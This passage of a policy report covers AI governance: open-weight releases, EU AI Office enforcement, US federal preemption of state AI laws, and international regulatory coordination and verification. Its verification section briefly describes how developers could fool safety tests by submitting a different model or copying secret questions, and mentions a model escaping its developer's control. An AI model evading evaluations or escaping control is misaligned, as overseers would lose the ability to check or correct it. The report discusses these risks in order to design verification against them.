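A purchasing ban would be simple to apply to a contractor that downloads a Chinese model itself, but harder to apply to one that buys software from a company that fine-tuned such a model and renamed it. Officials would need suppliers to disclose which model their product started from, and would have to decide whether the ban covers models distilled from Chinese ones. The chairs also recommended building up American open models. That approach deals more directly with the reason companies choose Chinese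 models, and it assumes open weights are worth having.

### When to publish

BIS accepted this too when it exempted published weights in 2025. It expected small research groups to use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies to build specialised products, as they already had with translation software. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that businesses gain more control over their data and running costs. The German hospital, for example, could keep its patients' records on its own machines. Open weights also give customers an alternative to the few companies that dominate the AI industry.

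These benefits are large for most models, even if a few models might be dangerous. Once the weights of a dangerous model are published, no single company can prevent the harm, so serious testing has to come first. A developer could sell API access for several months while outsiders look for dangerous abilities, and release the weights only if they find none. If they found one, the developer could still fix the model. The developer would lose some customers because of the delay, and independent researchers would have to start later. Those drawbacks are acceptable for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for one that summarises patients' notes.

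The hypothetical model is closer to the second kind. Its known fault is a wrong dose, which the French company and the hospital can each run their own checks to catch. Publishing its weights might even help, because the German medical-device authority could run thousands of children's cases through the original model without asking anyone in Shanghai for access.

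## Dividing authority between levels of government

Even if the German authority's tests traced the wrong doses to the original model, it could not order the Chinese developer to fix the model. The European Union has one main law on AI but divides its enforcement. Only the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise the French company's medical system and the hospital. In the United States, a few states have written the main safety rules for AI developers, and the dispute is over whether the federal government can override them.

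### One audit duty at two levels

A government has exclusive competence over a subject if no other level of government may make laws on it, even if the first has passed none. Under shared competence both levels may act, so they need a rule for what happens when their laws overlap. Preemption occurs when a higher level's law displaces state or local law, and it has three main forms. A federal floor lets states be stricter than federal law but not laxer. A ceiling stops them from being stricter. The narrowest form displaces state law only where it directly conflicts with federal law.

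Suppose a federal law requires AI developers to have one independent audit a year. One state requires two a year, and another requires one every two years.

| Division of power | State law: two audits a year | State law: one every two years | If there were no federal audit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive federal competence | Void | Void | States still could not require audits |
| Shared, with a federal floor | Stands | Gives way to the yearly audit | States decide |
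| Shared, with a federal ceiling | Cut back to one a year | Makes no difference, as the yearly audit applies anyway | States decide |
| Shared, direct conflicts only | Stands | Stands, but the yearly audit applies too | States decide |

The stricter state law survives under the last rule because a developer can obey both laws by having two audits. The two laws would conflict directly if the state required developers to publish the whole report and federal law forbade them to publish details of their security. American courts also displace state laws that obstruct a federal law's purpose, which is a much vaguer test. A developer might argue that Congress chose a yearly audit to limit costs and that a second one defeats this aim.

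A floor can be expensive if the two governments do not accept each other's auditors, because the developer in the stricter state would then need three audits a year instead of two.

The AI Act largely sets a ceiling on national rules. It harmonises the rules for the European market, which according to its preamble prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. Germany could not simply require a second audit of the French system. The Act sets only minimum protections for employees, however, so Germany could give nurses stronger protection against software that monitors their work.

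### What the AI Office supervises alone

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave the Office exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same corporate group. The Office has the same exclusive competence over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, which EU law defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

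The first group has several exceptions. National authorities keep authority over systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and over systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also keep authority over certain systems supplied by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

| Product or activity | Supervisor |
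|---|---|
| The Chinese developer's general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot the developer builds on that model | AI Office |
| The French company's dosing system | National authorities |
| The same system, if the developer bought the French company | National authorities, because it is a medical device |
| A system that decides who gets publicly funded treatment, if the developer bought the French company | AI Office |
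| The hospital's use of any of these | National authorities |

A change of ownership can therefore change the regulator even though the software and its patients stay the same. The rule makes sense when one company holds the evidence about both the model and the system, because a single investigation can cover both. It does not help with products like the dosing system, where the model comes from another company and a fault may originate in either the model or the system.

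National authorities have some influence over the systems they do not supervise. An authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must announce within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it refuses. That limit is reasonable for a dispute about paperwork but far too long if a system is hurting people. The Office must also warn a national authority before taking a system off that country's market.

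### Requests, inspections and fines

For the AI systems it supervises, the Office can ask for information by simple request or by binding decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if its reply is false. Officials can also enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company obstructs them.

Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file, and only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision. This prevents a national court from shielding a local company, but the company must take its main objections to a distant court.

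The Office can make a company's promises legally binding, impose fines and charge a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, the penalty could reach €500,000 a day, or €15 million over 30 days. The National Law Review compares these powers to those of European competition regulators.

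For models, by contrast, the Commission can demand documents from the provider, test the model itself if the documents are not enough, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq. Testing is the most useful of these powers against a foreign developer, because the Commission could run the dosing questions itself instead of relying on the developer's account.

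### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but 24 August is more likely because Borak (2026) reported the requests for the news service MLex on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

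The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 unnamed companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Some questions concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Mondaq reports that this second group alone had more than 30 companies, so the total may have been higher.

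The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider into thinking it need not answer. The rule that makes simple requests voluntary applies to AI systems, but a model provider that ignores a request risks the same maximum fine as it would for breaking its other duties.

A request is a preliminary step and does not mean the Office suspects a breach. The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", and it had held them for a year before it could fine anyone. Sending letters to companies that had avoided those discussions was a sensible next step, because a regulator that relies on voluntary cooperation learns least about the companies that refuse it.

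The Office also depends on others to report possible violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. The French company could use the last channel to report that the Chinese developer had withheld technical documents. It might hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace, although the Commission promises confidentiality.

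The Office's ability to act on the answers depends on its staff. The think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission was expanding its staff when enforcement began, according to the headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Epoch AI counts 201 general-purpose models, so a staff of 160 would have less than one person per model, though most of the models need little attention.

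The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but sets no figure and leaves funding to the ordinary EU budget. A panel of 60 independent experts can advise the Office. National authorities have a similar problem with resources, and the Commission has warned that enforcement also depends on member states appointing these authorities and resourcing them adequately.

### Overriding state laws without Congress

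The American Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, but a president cannot create such a law by signing an order. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 therefore directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws any money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme that is not used to build networks.

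In the first important test, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, but Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before a court had decided either case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may have contributed to the change, though technology companies were already pressing for one. The suits left no precedent to show whether a similar law elsewhere would survive.

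The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, took a different approach. On 1 July 2026 it voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". State law would be preempted only where it conflicts with a federal rule. Congress has passed no audit duty for AI developers, for example, so a state's audit duty would have little to conflict with.

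The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. That goes a little too far as a general statement, because federal agencies can displace state law with binding rules if Congress has given them the power. A policy statement is much weaker because it explains how an agency interprets the law, and a court can disagree.

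Political pressure has worked better than either legal theory. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican like the president, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, so the White House's opposition to his bill did not stop Utah's Republican voters from backing him.

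### The FRONTIER Act

Congress can expressly preempt state law, but it has been reluctant to do so without replacing it with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have banned state rules without creating federal ones.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that offered federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, which they expected the industry to use in court against other state laws. The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

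The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would place tiered obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, both measured over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a federally licensed organisation to report at least every six months on whether the framework is good enough, which an audit of compliance would not show.

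Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act*, as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers, protect children and decide what AI their own agencies buy. Colorado's new law would probably survive, because it covers decisions such as loans and hiring rather than catastrophic risk.

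A federal ceiling can leave a company with no audit requirement. Suppose a developer of a frontier model earned $600 million last year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years. Illinois would require a yearly audit from 2028. The developer would fall below the federal spending threshold, so the federal bill would not require an audit, and section 9(b) would stop Illinois from requiring one.

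The wording could also lead to lawsuits. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets, but a court might read "new" obligations to mean only those adopted after the bill. Section 9(b) also does not clearly cover a state law that banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, because such a ban does not require disclosure, audits or incident reporting. Illinois might then lose the power to require an audit but keep the more drastic power to forbid a release.

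Elsewhere the bill displaces state liability law. If a licensed organisation assessed a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue that organisation only in federal court, and only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This would encourage more organisations to offer assessments but give them less reason to be careful.

The bill centralises the rules but shares enforcement with the states. A state attorney general who opts in could receive reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. If the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. But if the federal government stopped enforcing the rules, states still could.

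### From a ceiling to a floor

Congress referred the bill to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, and bills that have not passed will lapse when they take over in January 2027.

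On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The full text is not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico story cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI that helps build new AI models.

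Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a federal floor in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump could also veto the bill, since a floor that lets states add burdens fits poorly with the "minimally burdensome national standard" the White House asked Congress for in March. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in a full House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted in favour.

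Under a federal floor, someone must also decide which state laws are "more protective". The Illinois audit requirement applies to companies based on their revenue and the federal one mainly based on their spending, so each would cover some developers that the other misses. If courts compared the laws as a whole, Illinois might lose its entire audit requirement because the federal bill is stricter on the largest companies. Comparing the laws company by company would preserve more protection. The federal bill should specify which method applies, or developers will argue about it for years.

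### One standard or many

The best argument for a national standard is that a developer normally releases the same model in all fifty states, and a catastrophe could happen in any of them. If California set a condition for release, the developer would probably meet it everywhere, and people in Ohio would live under a rule made by legislators they could not vote out. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and can pay for specialised testing. The June draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre $300 million over three years, a sum few states would spend on such work.

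The evidence on cost is much weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so only the other $39 billion or so could be direct savings. The whole estimate depends on the group's assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131, on many different subjects.

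Frontier developers currently face a patchwork consisting mainly of three state laws that share a template. If each of the three states required a separate $2 million audit, the $6 million total would be 1.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.012 per cent for one earning $50 billion. If all fifty states did the same, the smaller company would pay $100 million, or 20 per cent of its revenue. The industry's fear is therefore reasonable as a prediction, but frontier developers do not pay costs on that scale now.

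Preemption would not remove most ordinary compliance work. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* points out that businesses using AI would still need to keep inventories, collect documents from vendors and review risks.

States can respond that Congress would have had few models for its own bill without their laws. The federal safety duties in the June draft appear to draw on laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to analysts at the law firm DLA Piper cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States have also shown that regulation can win support from both parties. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked for a veto.

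This is good evidence that legislators learn from one another's drafts, but it doesn't yet show which rules prevent harm. California's law has been in force less than a year, New York's and Illinois's take effect in 2027, and no company has been audited under the Illinois law. A permanent ceiling now would end the states' experiment before it produced any results.

For catastrophic risk, a federal floor is better than a ceiling. It would protect people in states with no law and let states respond to new dangers while Congress was still debating them. Companies could get most of the savings they want without a ceiling. If Illinois accepted the federal audit report and asked only for what was missing from it, developers would rarely pay for the same work twice.

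## How regulators in different countries coordinate

Regulators in the European Union, Malaysia and China coordinate only as far as each agrees to, because no legislature could settle a dispute among them by passing a law, as Congress could if Illinois and the federal government disagreed over AI audits. Closer coordination between countries means their regulators give up more control.

### From shared information to a lead regulator

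Sharing information is the least demanding form of coordination. The German medical-device authority could warn its counterparts in Spain and Japan that a model recommends wrong doses for children, and each would decide for itself what to do. The German authority would give up only secrecy, but it would have to trust the others to protect patients' records and not to pass trade secrets to companies in their own countries.

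Regulators can also adopt common standards, such as a shared definition of a serious fault or a shared way of counting training compute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term regulatory interoperability for intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries write one technical standard into their laws. A country that later changes its definitions alone loses that consistency. It needs little trust in other regulators, because it still checks companies itself, but it has to trust whoever writes the standard.

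In joint testing, regulators examine a model together and see the same raw results. They have to show each other their methods, including test questions they keep secret from developers, who could otherwise train models to answer them. A leak by one regulator would spoil the test for all of them.

Mutual recognition of tests goes further, because a regulator accepts another's results instead of repeating the test. The International Electrotechnical Commission runs such a system for electrical products. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that the bodies assessing the products review one another's work, and that countries in the system are not allowed to repeat a test. Mutual recognition requires trust in the other body's competence and honesty, as well as some political goodwill. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising new Swiss assessments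 of medical devices when talks on a wider treaty collapsed, although the quality of Swiss testing had not declined.

A regulator may also accept another country's rules as equivalent to its own, even though they differ. The European Union tries to reduce bias in AI through legal duties, while the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) relies on voluntary standards and notices to users. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) concludes from such comparisons that the effect of rules matters more than their form. This principle is sensible, but a voluntary standard has the same effect as a law only if companies follow it, so the regulator needs evidence that they do. By accepting foreign rules, the regulator also gives up control over rules that protect its own public, and must trust a foreign government to keep enforcing them.

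Regulators need less trust in each other to accept foreign approvals when there is an international minimum standard. For example, China accepts a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

In the strongest form of coordination, a lead regulator decides for everyone, though others may keep a right to be consulted. The other regulators have to trust the lead regulator to protect foreigners as carefully as its own residents and to have enough staff to do so. European data-protection law uses lead authorities, and other authorities have often disagreed with them.

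### Home and host supervision of banks

No national supervisor can see all of an international bank, and AI supply chains present a similar problem. In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, began dividing supervision between a bank's home country and the host countries where it also operates.

The home supervisor licenses the parent bank and monitors the whole group's finances. Each host supervisor oversees local operations. It has more control over a subsidiary, which is a separate local company with its own capital, than over a branch, which is legally part of the foreign bank.

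For a large international bank, the supervisor in its home country sets up a supervisory college, a standing group that includes supervisors from the other main countries where the bank operates. Members agree on how to protect confidential information, then share what they know and jointly assess the bank's risks. They divide up inspections or carry them out together, and they plan for a crisis. The college usually has no legal power, so each supervisor still makes its own decisions.

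Coordination between supervisors failed in the case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were licensed in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Supervisors formed a college for it in the late 1980s, but none of them could supervise the whole group. The fraud continued until several countries closed the bank in July 1991. The Basel Committee then said that every international bank should have a home supervisor able to oversee the entire group, and that a host country's supervisor could restrict a bank without one.

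Even a country with a capable supervisor may be unable to cover the losses when a bank it supervises fails. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki took deposits from more than 300,000 British savers through a branch, which left Iceland with the main responsibility for supervising the branch. When the bank collapsed in 2008, Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not cover the losses, and the British government compensated the savers.

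Like BCCI, the imaginary AI case spans several countries, with the developer in China, its rented chips in Malaysia and its customer in France. A college could bring together the Cyberspace Administration of China as home supervisor with the European Commission and the Malaysian and Singaporean authorities as hosts. It could compare the training records with the hospital's reports of wrong doses. But China would have to show foreign officials a Chinese company's records, and the Europeans would have to believe the records were complete.

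### Substituted compliance in derivatives

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and the European Union tightened their rules on derivatives, and a French bank trading with American clients could face two sets of requirements for the same business. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, responded with substituted compliance, which lets such a bank meet certain American rules by obeying comparable French or EU ones.

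A foreign regulator or company first asks the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to compare the foreign country's rules with US rules. The CFTC does this one subject at a time, such as record keeping or risk management, and considers what the foreign rules achieve and how well the foreign regulator enforces them. It can accept all of the rules on a subject, accept some of them, or add conditions. The regulators also arrange access to each other's information. A foreign bank can then follow its home rules where the CFTC has accepted them, but it stays registered with the CFTC, which can still inspect it and punish violations.

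In December 2013 the CFTC accepted at least some of the rules of Australia, Canada, the European Union, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. Regulators found it much harder to agree on clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect money in advance in case one cannot pay. The European Commission and the CFTC argued for about three years over how much American clearing houses should collect, and settled in February 2016.

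Neither side's rule was always stricter, which was part of the trouble. For customers' futures trades, American rules required enough money to cover one day of price movements on every customer's position. European rules required enough for two days but let different customers' opposite positions cancel out. Suppose two customers of the same broker each need $10 million to cover one day. The American rule requires $20 million. If the customers have bet in opposite directions, the European rule might require nothing. If they have bet in the same direction, it requires about $28 million, because typical price movements grow with the square root of time (20 × √2 ≈ 28).

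Comparing rules across countries would be even harder for AI regulators than for financial regulators. Clearing houses measure their risks in money, but there is no common unit for comparing an American safety framework with a Chinese pre-release review. Substituted compliance would probably work best for narrow duties, such as keeping records and securing model weights, where officials can check whether two rules have the same result.

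### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, covering most of a country's AI rules at once. States would agree on minimum standards, write them into national law and apply them through their own regulators. The organisation would then check both the law and the country's ability to enforce it.

The proposal relies on trade restrictions to make countries comply. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. If Malaysia lost its certification, the German hospital might be unable to buy the French system, because the developer trained the original model there.

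Aviation already works roughly this way. ICAO audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but national regulators enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of international treaties that found most had failed to achieve their intended effects and that those with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

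One version of the standards would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The imaginary run, at 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2,000 chips, would need all three. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Suppose a country whose AI exports earn $1 billion a year is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it $400 million a year, with $100 million spent on a regulator and $300 million lost in sales to customers who wanted lenient rules. If it stays out, it loses its sales to members, so it gains by joining only if members buy more than 40 per cent of its exports.

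| Situation | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members buy 30% of its AI exports | $300 million | $400 million | Stay out |
| Members buy 60% | $600 million | $400 million | Join |
| Members buy 30% and refuse to sell it chips, which costs it another $200 million | $500 million | $400 million | Join |
| Members buy 60%, but a rival power punishes it for joining, at a cost of $300 million | $600 million | $700 million | Stay out |
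| It has joined, and a member that bought 25% then leaves, so that members buy 35% | $350 million | $400 million | Leave |

The first members therefore have the least reason to join, and the system becomes more attractive as it grows. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, shown in the last row, that if a large market left, others might follow in a cascade.

Another common weakness of international agreements is that punishing a country that breaks the rules is burdensome, so each member would rather leave it to the others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Members would then find it harder to ignore their obligations, though the agreement would also be harder to set up.

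An import ban would face the same difficulty as the proposed American ban on Chinese models in federal contracts. Customs officers can look up an airline's nationality, but they cannot tell where the model inside a medical program was trained. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export-control systems to need further development.

Membership is a more serious problem. Without the United States, the organisation would have little influence over chip exports, and without China it would leave out the developer's own government. Trager and colleagues note that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council shared an interest in regulating aviation and nuclear power, but do not fully share one in regulating AI. A government might try to use inspections to learn a rival's secrets, which is one reason the proposal leaves inspecting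 companies mainly to national regulators. The organisation could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade them to join, though it would give other members less influence.

### More than a hundred institutions

No such organisation exists, but there are many weaker ones. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic study of them in 2025, coding the characteristics of more than a hundred international AI institutions. The work grew out of a research agenda, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), which proposed measuring the regime complex by roughly how many institutions it has (scale), how much they differ (diversity) and how much they overlap (density). Geith's *The Birth of the AI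 Regime Complex* added whether some institutions have authority over others (hierarchy) and used a new dataset to follow the institutions from 2015 to 2024.

Guey and colleagues summarise the 2025 study as finding that AI institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and only weakly divide the work among themselves. The weak division of work matters most for coordination. In banking, home and host supervisors have different jobs, while many AI institutions seem to have much the same one. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) similarly warns of duplicated initiatives and contradictory rules, and adds that companies and other participants struggle to decide which body to engage with.

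A count of institutions does not measure their power, because it gives a list of principles the same weight as an organisation with inspectors. The study also ended too early to cover the newest bodies.

### What the existing bodies can do

The most practical cooperation happens in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China and Malaysia are not members. The members compare testing methods and tools, and in July 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice. The network can help with common standards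 and joint testing, but it cannot order a developer to submit a model or fix one.

The United Nations has the widest membership. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet to discuss policy. The panel reports on the evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. Sabbah and Uziel, who work for Israel's National Digital Agency, think the UN is too slow to lead on AI and would give undue weight to non-democratic states. Slowness is a good reason not to let the UN approve models, but it matters much less for a yearly summary of the science. The concern about non-democratic states applies to almost any body that includes China, and an agreement without China would not cover a Chinese developer at home.

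China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

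A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other institutions and instruments. They scored how strongly each one emphasised certain principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the EU AI Act −2 and the UN's panel and dialogue 0. WAICO was also the only organisation in the sample that both opened membership to every state and strongly emphasised sovereignty and development.

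Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would mainly attract developing countries and that few of its members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which was founded mostly by advanced economies. The known members fit the first prediction well, though Brazil belongs to both organisations. Guey and colleagues expected WAICO to serve mainly as a forum where developing countries agree on common positions. It may also help them train staff and obtain technology, but its published aims give it no power to inspect a data centre or recognise a test.

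Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could let one government warn the other that a model had escaped its developer's control, or explain that an apparent attack was an accident. Rivals can agree to one because it requires very little trust, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other tells it.

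Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. The new board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, which quotes Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on the plan. This would give it a much larger role than the Financial Stability Board, which does not approve banks' products and cannot bind its members. On 3 December 2026 Solomon said the need had become more urgent but did not directly answer whether the board would definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

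In September, Canada, Germany and 18 other countries called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the European Union renewed its efforts after the American elections in November, hoping that Trump's weaker position would make agreement easier. Canada and its allies could start without the United States by sharing tests and warnings, but they would struggle to test American models before release unless the companies cooperated or risked losing access to those countries' markets.

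### Checking claims about compute and testing

All the closer forms of coordination require regulators to check whether a foreign company or government is telling the truth. An open letter to EU leaders, also summarised by Uuk, points out that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

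*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments could verify an agreement on AI development when each suspects the other of cheating. To track AI chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Or each chip could prove roughly where it is by how fast it answers a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai. However, the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place.

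The next step is to check what the chips are doing, which a data centre could support by keeping a register of its work to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose two countries agree to ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 per cent of top speed, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a forbidden run needs about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and would have to account for at least 14.7 million of them, or 68 per cent. Inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained hours across sites, because a developer could split a run between them.

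The inspectors could test the register by repeating a random sample of the jobs and comparing the results. If they repeated 5 per cent of the jobs and the operator had falsified 50 entries, the sample would include at least one false entry about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart think would be difficult to achieve.

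Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do by dividing them into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but training one large model across the groups would be much harder. With a model of 70 billion parameters, each exchange of updates could involve 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. A hundred thousand exchanges would take three and a half years. But developers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties for verification.

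A developer facing a safety test could submit a safer model than the one it sells, copy the regulator's secret questions, or refuse the test for fear that officials will copy its model's weights. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved, could help with all three problems. It would keep the weights and the questions hidden, and confirm that the tested model has the same weights as the one customers use. The European Commission could then put its questions about children's doses to the Chinese model without receiving a copy of it. However, existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government, and the technology does not ensure that the test itself is good.

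Scher and Thiergart expected most of the technical methods to take years to develop, but thought that greater physical access could often replace them. Inspections, staff interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology. Foreign inspectors would need the Malaysian government's consent to inspect the 2,000 chips in Malaysia. So far, the government has planned only to collect data centres' own figures on chips and electricity.

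## Reporting one incident to several regulators

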